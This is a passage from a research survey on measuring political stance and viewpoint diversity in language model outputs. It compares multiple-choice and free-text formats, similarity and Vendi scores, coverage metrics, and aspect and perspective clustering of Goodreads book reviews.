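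The eight models also closely resembled one another. The average Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two least similar models was 0.02, so asking several of them would have added little variety. On 20 issues, the researchers compared the models with visitors to a voting website who identified as Democrats or Republicans. The models were much closer to the Democrats, but on half the issues they were more one-sided than either party's voters. For instance, Democrats split almost evenly on the death penalty, while the models wrote against it far more often than for it. Text-davinci-003 had exaggerated Democratic opinion in a similar way on OpinionQA.

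A stance label can also miss a second viewpoint in the text. When asked for a positive text, GPT-4o-mini usually complied on 167 issues, but on 77 of those it also tended to mention a drawback. The researchers treat this hedging as a mild distortion because the user didn't ask for it, but it gives a reader who knows only one side of the issue a broader view.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, applied the method to six newer models before Sweden's election in September 2026. They turned 107 propositions from questionnaires that match voters with parties into Swedish writing tasks and collected 148,302 responses. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Large had similar profiles. ChatGPT wrote neutral or ambivalent text more often, and Grok 4.3 differed most from the others on topics such as migration, crime and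 gender. All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, but their distances from the parties did not differ statistically significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. So the models were less uniform than those of 2024, and their stances depended more on the issue than on any party.

### Direct comparisons on newer models

In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of the two formats. They had ten models answer five-point multiple-choice questions and write free text on contentious topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. Three model judges scored the free text on the same five-point scale. For seven open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 27B, the matched scores had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side of the issue in 70.6 percent of cases.

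The researchers also changed the political slant of the questions, in one test by swapping loaded terms such as "illegal immigrants" and "undocumented migrants". All ten models moved toward the side associated with the term, in both formats. The seven open-weight models switched sides in 24 percent of multiple-choice pairs and about 10 percent of free-text pairs, although the free-text figure ranged from 8 to 21 percent depending on the judge. The three commercial models switched sides in 7 percent of multiple-choice pairs and 1 percent of free-text pairs. Most of their multiple-choice switches came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched in 21 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite almost never did.

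The models' free-text answers were less sensitive to loaded terms than their multiple-choice answers, but more sensitive to slanted premises. When a question emphasized, say, the pressure immigration puts on public services or its contribution to economic growth, eight of the ten models shifted more in free text. The researchers caution that format alone may not explain the difference, because the tasks also differed. In multiple choice the model rated a slanted statement, while in free text it answered a question that contained the slant.

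*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) used 4,600 social media posts by politicians in 23 countries. In one experiment, for each of 2,000 posts, Gemma 3 12B answered five multiple-choice questions, wrote a reply to the politician, and wrote a comment to post when sharing it. A model judge labeled each reply and comment as supporting, opposing, neutral or unsure. In 1,460 cases, at least four of the five multiple-choice answers agreed. The reply's label matched those answers in 60 percent of these cases, and the comment's label matched in 55 percent.

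Two annotators then examined 30 disagreements, covering 90 answers across the three formats. The judge had mislabeled only three answers. In 22 answers, the model agreed or disagreed weakly, with hesitation or qualifications. Ten addressed a side issue instead of the main claim, nine cited missing context, and five were refusals, all in multiple choice. In seven, the model judged the person or group in the post instead of the proposal. The sample is small, and the researchers picked cases from the most common patterns of disagreement, but it suggests that formats can differ in several ways besides a direct change from support to opposition.

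### What surveys of people add

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Too Open for Opinion?*, argue that researchers who simulate people with language models should use free text much more. Of 53 simulation studies they reviewed, only 11 had any free-text component and 4 relied mainly on it. They base their argument largely on research about open and closed questions in human surveys. Open questions can bring out views that the survey writer didn't anticipate, and they don't steer people toward a fixed set of categories. They also discourage guessing and show how respondents understood the question.

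In an American experiment, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked people what is most important for children to learn to prepare them for life. When a list included "to think for themselves", 62 percent chose it. Without a list, only 5 percent gave a similar answer. The list may have reminded people of something they valued but wouldn't have mentioned, or it may have drawn people who had something else in mind to an attractive answer, so neither figure is clearly the true one. Because people's answers also depend on the format, a gap between a model's multiple-choice answers and its free text doesn't by itself show that the model is unlike people.

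Ma and colleagues apply the same reasoning to models. A simulated conservative who doubts climate policy might cite its cost or distrust of scientists, and a researcher can check whether that explanation suits the person described, which isn't possible with only a choice of "disagree". Theirs is a position paper with no experiments, and some of the benefits of open questions for human respondents may not carry over to models. A person may use an open question to say something personal, whereas a model may produce the same stock justification for many personas, as the tropes show.

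The main objection to free text is that it is harder to code and compare than multiple-choice answers. Survey researchers write a codebook, train several people to apply it, and measure how often they agree. Model judges cost less than human coders but introduce errors of their own. In the study by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, two judges put an open-weight model's text in the same category (for, neutral or against) 70 to 78 percent of the time, but they agreed only 40 to 58 percent of the time on text from the three commercial models. Researchers also have more freedom in how they divide and label free text, so two teams could draw different conclusions from the same responses.

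Another obstacle is that most existing surveys contain few open answers, so researchers often have no matching human texts to compare with a model's. If the human reference consists of choices from a list, a closed format may suit the comparison better, and Ahnert and colleagues found that forced choices did well at predicting individuals' survey answers. Predicting how an assistant will respond to its users is a different task. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared models' questionnaire scores for values and personality with the responses they were likely to give to real users' queries, and found that the questionnaires were an unreliable guide.

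### A different opinion or a different expression

Much of the gap between formats comes from how each lets a model express its views. A model that argues both sides in an essay has to pick one when the list has no neutral option, so its answer doesn't show that it saw both sides. General tendencies to agree or disagree with statements add to the gap. Some small models also give inconsistent answers even to questions that aren't matters of opinion. Merzlyakova and colleagues give the example of a story that settles who is bad at math: a girl finds math class too easy, and a boy is afraid of failing because math is too hard. When asked who is bad at math, Gemma 3 12B chose "undetermined" from a list, strongly disagreed with the statement that the boy is bad at math, and answered "The boy" in free text.

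Scoring errors and hedging don't explain all of the difference between formats. In the comparison by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, the judges' combined ratings correlated at 0.85 with human ratings on a sample of texts. If the human ratings are correct and the judges' errors are unrelated to the multiple-choice answers, perfect scoring would raise the correlation between formats from 0.58 to only about 0.58 / 0.85 = 0.68. In the Political Compass experiment, the models were told to take a side in both formats and the classifier was almost perfect, yet GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B still reversed their stance on about a third of the propositions. On some of these, a user who asked for a blog post would have received an argument against a statement that the model endorsed in the questionnaire.

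Asking whether the model itself changed its opinion is less useful, because it may not have had one settled opinion to change. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the models they tested had a stable position on some propositions, while on others each prompt was more like a draw from a range of opinions. They recommend limiting claims to the kind of use a study tested. Checking many wordings within one format does not justify a broader claim. For example, on one proposition, Mistral 7B agreed under all ten multiple-choice wordings and disagreed in all ten writing tasks.

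## Measuring how varied texts are without naming the viewpoints

Researchers can label a text's stance only if there is a proposition to agree or disagree with, and many requests to a model don't contain one. Book reviews, advice and stories can differ in ways that nobody listed beforehand. Researchers can measure how varied such texts are without first deciding which viewpoints they express. The simplest methods reduce a set of texts to one number, while a more recent method checks how many human texts have a model text close to them.

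### Single scores for a set of texts

The most common score is the average similarity between texts. A program computes an embedding of each text, then the cosine similarity of each pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. The average over all pairs is high when a model repeatedly writes similar texts.

The average similarity can be high even when a model's answers are divided. Suppose two answers on the same side of the car-free question have a similarity of 0.9, and two on opposite sides have 0.7. Fifty answers all in favor of expansion average 0.90, and fifty split evenly between expansion and no change average about 0.80.

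Friedman and Dieng proposed a score that is easier to interpret. To compute the score that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, introduced, a researcher makes a table of the similarities between all n texts and divides every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, written λ, are n numbers that add up to 1 and describe how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

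Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

It gives an effective number of different texts, from 1 if they are all identical to n if no two have anything in common. Ecologists express a habitat's diversity in the same way, as an effective number of species.

If two answers have a similarity of 1 when they take the same position and 0 when they don't, residents who split 50/30/20 over the three car-free positions score 2.8, and a model that splits 70/30/0 scores 1.8. Like entropy, the score doesn't depend on which position has which share, so a model that splits 20/30/50 also scores 2.8. The measure of similarity strongly affects the score. Three equally common positions score 3 if the similarity between each pair is 0, but only 1.9 if it is 0.7.

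Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 scores of this kind on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They separately changed the number of topics in a set, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, and how different the topics were. A good score should rise with each of these. No score responded to only one, so a rise can't show which kind of variety increased. They advise against using the average distance between pairs of texts, the counterpart of average similarity. The Vendi score did better, and a score based on a network of the texts did best overall. Results for some scores also changed with the embedding model. Wikipedia topics are much easier to tell apart than opinions on one topic, so these scores may do worse on opinionated text.

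### Sentiment and topics in book reviews

The spread of a specific feature, such as sentiment, is easier to interpret than a distance between embeddings. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) measured such spreads to test for "generative monoculture", their term for model output that is less varied than the human writing the models probably learned from.

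The comparison used 742 books from the review site Goodreads, with ten human reviews of each. Five models wrote up to ten reviews per book. One program labeled each review as positive or negative, and another assigned it to one of about 2,000 topics. The table gives the share of books whose average sentiment was above 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. With at most ten reviews per book, an average that high means every review was positive.

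| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B, base model | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B, tuned on example conversations | 44.7% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat, tuned with human feedback | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |

The models' reviews of each book also covered fewer topics than people's, and a group of topics with words such as "rob" and "kill" appeared much less often in them. Asking the models to write as particular people lowered the figure from 82.1 to 58.1 percent for Llama 2 Chat, but only from 100 to 97.6 percent for GPT-4. Raising the temperature added little variety before the text became incoherent. At a temperature of 1.5 with no other limit on word choice, only about half of the model's reviews were coherent enough to use.

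Wu and colleagues don't regard all narrowing as harmful. In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet used a narrower range of algorithms than people did on programming problems, but their solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct. A book review has no correct answer, so losing the negative reviews is harder to defend.

The sentiment result shows the direction of the narrowing, which average similarity can't do. But a review that criticizes the plot and then recommends the book gets the same label as one with only praise, so the figures show that negative verdicts disappeared, not which criticisms disappeared with them. The models are also from 2023 and early 2024, so the percentages don't describe current ones.

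### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, applied average similarity to a much wider range of requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and chose 100 for testing. More than 70 models each answered every test request 50 times, and the main results cover 25 of those models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

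For 79 percent of the pairings of a model with a request, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word. The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

It is hard to tell whether 0.8 is high without a suitable comparison. Jiang and colleagues report that randomly paired answers from the whole collection have similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, and note that this only gives a sense of the scale. Two answers to the same request share a subject, much of their vocabulary and often a format, even when they express different ideas.

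In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) looked for a fairer comparison using answers from 43 of the original models. They paired answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 when a language model identified the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all pairs in the original study, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models therefore do repeat themselves, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

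Neither study compares the models with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowd workers, but didn't use the submissions because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Anyone who now collects human answers online for comparison faces the same problem.

#### Counting ideas instead of distances

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is the request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional map of the embeddings, the answers appeared to form a large group about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had Claude Fable 5 label the images in all 750 answers. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a weaver in 13.6 percent, less often than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many other images appeared more rarely.

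These labels are more informative than a similarity score because they show which idea dominates. They don't show whether the models use it too often, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics the researchers tried, so most other topics would have made a less striking example.

### Variety of opinion and variety of wording

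A set of texts can become more varied in wording without containing more ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rewording a request for a metaphor in five ways, for example by telling the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. They measured variety with effective rank, a close relative of the Vendi score. The poet prompt raised it from 44 to 120, averaged over the 12 topics. The effective number of ideas, counted from a language model's labels, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant. The labels are imperfect, because the labeling model couldn't classify 39 to 45 percent of the answers to the strongest rewordings, compared with 20 percent for the original request.

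Texts that disagree can also have little distance between them. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested how well three embedding models found arguments that supported or attacked a given claim. Even with the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7 percent of the results were on the right topic but the wrong side. Further training reduced this to 2 percent on similar arguments, but most studies of variety use embedding models without such training.

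On the car-free question, ten answers that all recommend expansion, but in the styles of a poet, a lawyer and a teacher, could therefore score as more varied than ten plainly written answers divided among all three positions. A low score also doesn't show whether the position a model leaves out is expansion with exemptions or no change.

### Coverage measured around each human text

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, replace the single score with a comparison against individual human texts. A researcher can then read the human texts that no model text came near. The method has four steps:

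1. Divide the human texts at random into two equal groups, a reference group and a held-out group, and collect as many model texts as there are in each.
2. Compute embeddings of all the texts and reduce them to the dimensions that explain at least 90 percent of the variation in the reference group.
3. Measure the distance from each reference text to its 15th-nearest neighbor in the reference group. The median of these distances becomes the radius, ε, for every text.
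4. Count a reference text as covered if at least one model text lies within ε of it.

This gives two scores:

Coverage = (reference texts with a model text within ε) / (all reference texts)

In-boundary rate = (model texts with a reference text within ε) / (all model texts)

These two measures are geometric versions of coverage and validity. To find out what a good score would be, the researchers compute both again with the held-out human texts in place of the model's. Coverage then measures how much of one group's writing is covered by the writing of a second group of the same size.

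The paper illustrates the scores with uses for a rope. Four people suggest "Lasso cattle", "Lasso cows and steer", "Create a swing" and "Wear it as a belt". A model generates "Lasso cattle", "Create a swing" and "Use it as a lash". The model's first answer is close to both human answers about lassoing, and its second matches the swing. None of its answers is close to the belt, so coverage is 3/4. The lash is not close to any human answer, so the in-boundary rate is 2/3.

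Coverage counts texts, not ideas. The people had three ideas and the model covered two of them, but lassoing counts twice because two people suggested it. Common ideas therefore carry more weight, as they do when researchers weight viewpoints by how many people hold them. How often the model expresses each idea matters much less, because one model text is enough to cover all the human texts near it. A model could mention a common idea once in 2,000 answers and still cover everyone who shares it, although Yang and colleagues present the method as a measure of distributional pluralism.

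### What the models reached

The researchers used three tasks: suggesting uses for a rope, listing ten words as different from one another as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. The human texts used for comparison were existing answers to the first two tasks and stories from the website Archive of Our Own. The researchers tested five open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all far weaker than the leading models of 2026. Each figure in the table is an average over 50 random divisions of the human texts, and the model figures are also averaged over the five models.

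| | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.208 | 0.220 | 0.399 |
| Coverage, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.495 | 0.552 | 0.534 |
| Coverage, held-out people | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.885 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 0.3 | 0.971 | 0.985 | 0.973 |
| In-boundary rate, models at temperature 1.0 | 0.917 | 0.969 | 0.959 |
| In-boundary rate, held-out people | 0.900 | 0.930 | 0.899 |

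At the higher temperature, the models' texts covered a little over half as many of the human texts as other people's texts did. The models had higher in-boundary rates than people at both temperatures, but this is not an advantage. It reflects that the models stayed closer to what many people write, while about one in ten people wrote something unlike anything in the reference group.

The shortfall was largest for the most isolated human texts. The researchers sorted the reference texts into ten bands, from those with many close neighbors to those with the fewest. For the best combination of model and temperature on each task, they divided the model's coverage by that of the held-out people. The result was 0.70 for rope uses overall but 0.41 in the three most isolated bands. For word lists it fell from 0.75 to 0.24, and for fan fiction from 0.62 to 0.41. Isolation here means only that a text's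 embedding is unusual. The text need not come from a minority group or express an unpopular opinion.

Collecting more model texts raised coverage, but not to the human level. The pooled output of all five models at both temperatures contained ten times as many texts as the held-out people had written, and its coverage reached 84 percent of the human level for rope uses, 89 percent for word lists and 79 percent for fan fiction. With the original number of texts, the mixture did not consistently improve on the best single model.

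#### How much depends on the radius

A larger radius makes every text easier to cover, so a coverage figure means little without its radius. The table shows the models' average coverage as a fraction of people's at four radius settings. The text above uses the median setting.

| Radius, as a percentile of the neighbor distances | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
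| 50th (median) | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 75th | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| 90th | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The models fall short of people at every radius, and also with two other embedding models. But the size of the gap depends largely on which radius the researchers chose, so a claim that models reach "half" of human writing holds only for one definition of closeness.

Two people and two language models judged 600 pairs of neighboring texts to check whether texts that are close together have similar content. They found the human and model answers clearly similar for 77 percent of covered rope uses and 23 percent of uncovered ones. In fan fiction, only 52 percent of covered stories clearly shared a theme with the nearest model story, and only 32 percent clearly shared events. A reader might therefore find many of the "covered" stories quite different from anything the model wrote.

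The method showed some of what the models missed. Qwen2.5-7B covered 1,085 of 2,000 human stories. The covered stories named Harry Potter characters more often (89 percent, against 60 percent of the uncovered ones) and contained more dialogue. Uncovered stories more often included characters from outside the series and used more sentence fragments. The task may explain some of these differences, because the model wrote a complete short story on request, while fans wrote for a community that already knew the conventions.

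Coverage also differs from variety within a model's own output. Across the ten combinations of model and temperature, the rank correlation between the two was 0.69 for rope uses, 0.66 for word lists and only 0.35 for fan fiction. The variety of a model's stories is therefore a poor predictor of how many human stories it covers.

#### From fan fiction to opinions

None of the three tasks involves giving an opinion on a contested question, so these experiments don't test whether models would also miss unusual opinions. That inference from idea generation and fiction is plausible, since a model that tends to produce common uses for a rope may also tend to produce common reasons for a policy.

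The measurement may also work less well for opinions. "Car-free streets help local shops" and "car-free streets hurt local shops" share nearly all their words, and an embedding model that responds mainly to topic would place them close together. A language model that only wrote the first could then appear to cover people who believe the second. Before applying the method to opinions, researchers would need to check that opposing answers fall outside each other's radius. Alternatively, they could divide texts into recurring remarks and measure the coverage of those, as Majer and colleagues do in their study of book reviews.

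### When one answer contains several views

Similar answers don't always mean that viewpoints are missing. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that a tuned model gathers its base model's views into one answer. If so, the model's answers will resemble one another, but each reader will see several viewpoints.

In the main comparison, Llama 2 7B and its chat version each answered 434 yes-or-no questions on controversial topics five times. The average word overlap between answers to the same question, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model. Although this looks like a loss of variety, the average length also rose, from 37 words to 412. When GPT-4 sorted the answers by stance, most of the base model's gave only one side, while most of the chat model's gave both.

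The researchers then used 50 other open-ended questions to check what the chat model left out. GPT-4 rated how helpful each of the base model's answers was and how fully a chat answer covered it. Material missing from the chat answers tended to be unhelpful.

This weakens any claim of homogeneity that rests on comparing whole answers to contested questions. Ten answers that each explain all three positions on car-free streets would have a Vendi score near 1, and so would ten answers that each explain only the case for expansion. The metaphor experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues shows that newer models also put several ideas in one answer. Of the 750 answers about time, 132 offered several metaphors, and most of those answers came from five of the 15 models. The effective number of images was 6.2 with these answers included, but 1.9 among answers that gave only one metaphor.

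The argument explains less in other cases. For the rope task, Yang and colleagues split each model's list into single uses before comparing them, so listing many uses together couldn't lower coverage. A model that gathers views should also write mixed book reviews, but in the Goodreads experiment every review GPT-4 wrote without a persona was labeled positive. Using a single label per review may have hidden some criticisms, but negative verdicts were still missing.

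*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* also covers only models of up to 7 billion parameters and two sets of English questions, and it can't detect views that the base model never expressed. Its finding applies to the training those models received, and other training can have a different effect. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of value disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. The training used only multiple-choice questions, but the models increasingly took the trained side in free-form answers too. With more training, they also became worse at arguing for the other side when asked to.

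The experiment shows that later training can remove a viewpoint from a model's usual answers instead of including it in longer ones. It doesn't show how narrow current assistants are, because commercial training combines many aims and is seldom so one-sided. In multiple-choice tests, the models that had become hard to steer mostly could no longer recognize which answer expressed the requested value. Training them only on that recognition task restored much of their steerability, but their default answers remained mostly one-sided.

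## Extracting perspectives from opinionated reviews

In June 2026, Majer and colleagues published a method for identifying remarks that people make and a model never does, which can't be done with a similarity score for a set of texts. They tried it on book reviews. They break human reviews into sentences, find the remarks that recur, and check which of them also appear when models review the same books. They then group whole reviews by the mix of remarks in them. Some models made nearly every kind of remark that people made, but their reviews fell into far fewer groups than people's reviews did.

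The human reviews come from the website Goodreads, which Majer and colleagues chose because its reviews are full of opinions but aren't explicitly about politics. They used the McAuley Lab's *Goodreads Datasets*, which holds 15.7 million reviews gathered in late 2017, too early for chatbots to have written them.

The sample consists of 100 English-language books with more than 1,500 reviews each, 20 from each of five genres. Each genre's 20 books are the five with the highest average ratings, the five with the lowest, the five with the most divided ratings, and the five with the most reviews. Popular fiction dominates the list, which includes *Pride and Prejudice*, *Gone Girl* and *Fifty Shades of Grey*. The five young-adult books with the most divided ratings are all by Stephenie Meyer, the author of *Twilight*.

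### From sentences to aspects

An aspect, in this study, is a recurring kind of remark, such as a complaint that the plot is slow. The researchers find the aspects separately for each book:

1. A program splits each review into sentences and treats each sentence as one remark.
2. A small embedding model computes an embedding of each sentence.
3. A program called UMAP reduces each embedding to five numbers while trying to keep similar sentences close together.
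4. A clustering program called HDBSCAN looks for dense groups among the sentences of 1,000 human reviews. Each group is an aspect. The program decides how many there are and sets aside sentences that belong to none.
5. The sentences of 500 other human reviews, and of the models' reviews, then go to the aspects they fit.

Majer and colleagues measure Overton pluralism by aspect coverage, the share of these aspects that appear at least once in a model's reviews of the book. They measure distributional pluralism by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's and people's shares of sentences on each aspect.

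The aspects come only from human reviews, so a remark that no person makes can't become an aspect. The method therefore measures coverage but not validity. The paper doesn't state how many aspects a typical book has, but its entropy figures imply about 44. People's sentences have an entropy of 5.02 bits, which is 0.92 of the maximum, so the maximum is about 5.5 bits, the entropy of 44 equally common aspects.

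### From aspects to perspectives

A perspective is the mix of aspects that one whole review contains. If n₁ sentences of a review belong to the first aspect, n₂ to the second and so on, and N is the total, then

Perspective = (n₁/N, n₂/N, …, nₖ/N)

where k is the number of aspects. Sentences that belong to no aspect don't count toward N.

Suppose a novel has three aspects: the plot is slow, the heroine is likable, and the prose is beautiful. Anna writes, "The first half took me weeks. Nothing happens until page 200. I did like the heroine. I read it on a train." Her last sentence doesn't match any aspect. Ben makes the same two points, with eight sentences on the plot and four on the heroine. Carla writes one sentence praising the heroine and two praising the prose.

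| Reviewer | Slow plot | Likable heroine | Beautiful prose | Perspective (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 0 | 67/33/0 |
| Ben | 8 | 4 | 0 | 67/33/0 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0/33/67 |

Anna and Ben have the same perspective, although Ben's review is much longer. A model that wrote only reviews like theirs would cover two of the three aspects and one of the two perspectives.

Real reviews rarely match this exactly, so the researchers cluster them again. HDBSCAN didn't work well on these sparser data, and the published results use k-means, which sorts items into a preset number of groups, here five per book. A model covers a perspective if at least one of its reviews falls into the corresponding group.

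### How many aspects the models covered

The study tested GPT-4.1 mini, a small version of Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 8B, and two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model whose training data are public. All five date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores don't describe the leading models of late 2026. The prompt told each model that it had just finished a book and asked for a review and a rating from 1 to 5.

Each model wrote 100 reviews per book in each of three settings. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7 and the high-temperature setting used 1.5. In the persona setting, every review used a different persona from a large collection of machine-written descriptions. The table gives average aspect coverage in percent.

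| Model | Baseline | High temperature | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 41.4 | 51.9 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 76.1 | 92.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 71.8 | 76.9 | 97.9 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 72.7 | 83.8 | 75.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59.3 | 74.4 | 69.1 |

Personas raised coverage by 24 to 28 percentage points for GPT-4.1 mini, Llama and Gemini, far more than a higher temperature did. The paper describes personas as consistently better than temperature, but both OLMo models did better with the higher temperature than with personas. Some of their gain from temperature may be spurious, because a garbled sentence can be matched to an aspect by accident. Wu and colleagues discarded incoherent reviews before scoring them, but Majer and colleagues report no such filter. Larger models didn't always have higher coverage, since OLMo 2 1B beat GPT-4.1 mini in every setting.

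Full coverage is easy to reach, since a single sentence in 100 reviews is enough to cover an aspect. The divergence scores are stricter because they account for proportions. With personas, the divergence from people fell from 0.22 to 0.12 for Gemini and from 0.33 to 0.26 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 mini therefore still distributed its remarks quite differently from people, and Majer and colleagues conclude that rarer aspects remain underrepresented. They don't report aspect coverage or divergence for the held-out human reviews, so it is hard to tell how much of Gemini's remaining 0.12 is sampling noise.

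The models' sentences about the same aspect were also repetitive. Their average similarity was 0.68 for GPT-4.1 mini at baseline, compared with 0.30 for people. Gemini with personas matched the human figure.

A separate test compared star ratings for ten books, with 300 reviews from each source. People gave an average of 3.52 stars. Personas brought GPT-4.1 mini's average close to that, from 4.07 at baseline to 3.48, but its ratings varied much less than people's, with a standard deviation of 0.70 compared with 1.30. Gemini's ratings were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 0.98, but with personas its average fell well below people's, to 3.02.

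### What the models left out

To see which kinds of remark were missing, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini assign each aspect of the ten books to one of 24 categories. Some are fairly objective, such as plot, characters and writing style, while others are subjective, such as enjoyment, emotional impact and whether the book met the reader's expectations. Personas generally helped with the subjective categories, perhaps because a prompt without one gives the model a title and an author to discuss but no particular reader with feelings about the book. They helped even GPT-4.1 mini, though it still left many aspects out. For the OLMo models, a higher temperature made more difference than personas did.

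These results depend on the aspects being real categories rather than accidents of the clustering. Majer and colleagues checked this with an intruder test. They gave GPT-4.1 five sentences, four from one aspect and one from another, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be correct 20 percent of the time.

| The four sentences from one aspect | Intruder from a random aspect | Intruder from the nearest aspect |
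|---|---|---|
| Closest to the aspect's center | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Chosen at random | 77.4% | 72.4% |

Accuracy hardly depended on how similar the other aspect was, but it dropped by about 20 points when the sentences came from anywhere in the aspect rather than only from its center. The aspects are therefore less distinct toward their edges. This matters for coverage because a single sentence at the edge of an aspect counts as much as one at its center.

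#### Aspects that mix praise and criticism

One error in the intruder test involved an aspect about lists of must-read books. The aspect grouped several recommendations with a sentence from a reviewer who didn't understand why the book was on such lists. A model that only endorsed the lists would cover this aspect, so it would also get credit for the doubter's opinion.

The paper mentions clashing sentiment within a cluster as an error but doesn't estimate how often it happens. It may be common, since texts that disagree often score as similar, as *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) also found with several standard similarity measures. Wright and colleagues avoided the problem by sorting texts into supporting and opposing groups before clustering their sentences, whereas Majer and colleagues cluster all of a book's sentences together.

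The consequences probably differ between models. On a scale from −1 to 1, human reviews in the ten-book test had an average sentiment of 0.03, while GPT-4.1 mini's baseline reviews averaged 0.92. Some aspects GPT-4.1 mini covers may be ones that people mostly raise as complaints. Gemini with personas averaged 0.26 and gave lower ratings than people did, so its high coverage is less likely to hide a lack of criticism.

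### Why the perspective scores are so much lower

The next table gives the average percentage of perspectives that each model's reviews covered. The held-out human reviews covered 97.6% on average.

| Model | Baseline | High temperature | Personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.9 | 40.8 | 50.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.7 | 36.4 | 38.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 33.8 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 43.4 | 51.6 | 39.5 |
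| OLMo 2 7B | 38.4 | 44.7 | 44.4 |

No model passed 51.6 percent in any setting. The models' reviews of a typical book fell into 1.4 to 2.5 of the five groups, while people's reviews fell into 4.9.

Gemini, which covered almost every aspect with personas, had the lowest perspective coverage in all three settings. With personas, the five models rank in exactly the reverse order on perspectives as on aspects, and GPT-4.1 mini moves from last on aspects to first on perspectives. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but a measure that reverses their ranking is clearly measuring something other than the range of remarks.

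Majer and colleagues call the models' diversity "merely performative" because the reviews touch on many things while their overall perspectives stay much the same. This could well happen, for example, if 44 people each wrote only about the one aspect of a novel they cared about, all of them different, while a model mentioned all 44 in every review. The model would cover every aspect, but all its reviews would have the same mix and fall into one group. A reader of any one of them would learn about many sides of the book, which is closer to Overton pluralism than one would infer from the perspective score. But no review would represent a reader who cares about only one aspect, such as the ending.

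Text that people appear to have written with a chatbot can show a similar pattern. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) surveyed 250 people. Among the 199 whose survey allowed copying and pasting, it flagged 46 as probably having used AI, based on what they copied and pasted or their own reports. Human raters found the flagged answers more detailed. Yet when asked whom they would most like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 named a scientist, compared with one of the others.

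### Review length as another explanation

Differences in review length, which have little to do with opinions, could also lower the perspective scores. The paper defines a perspective by the proportions of its aspects, but its description of the implementation uses counts, so the second clustering would represent each review by its number of sentences on each aspect. Majer and colleagues don't discuss this difference, and its possible effect on their results is an inference from the published method.

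K-means groups reviews that are close together. In the example, when reviews are compared by proportions, Anna's and Ben's are at distance 0, and Carla's is 0.94 from both. By counts, Anna's review is 6.7 from Ben's but only 2.8 from Carla's. If k-means formed two groups from the counts, it would put Anna's complaint about the slow plot with Carla's praise of the prose, because both reviews are short, and leave Ben's longer version of Anna's opinion by itself.

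This is a known problem in text clustering. *Spherical Double K-Means* (2025) explains that ordinary distance can separate two documents with the same proportions of words if one is longer, and recommends using the angle between them instead. The Stanford NLP Group's textbook defines k-means for documents already scaled to remove differences in length.

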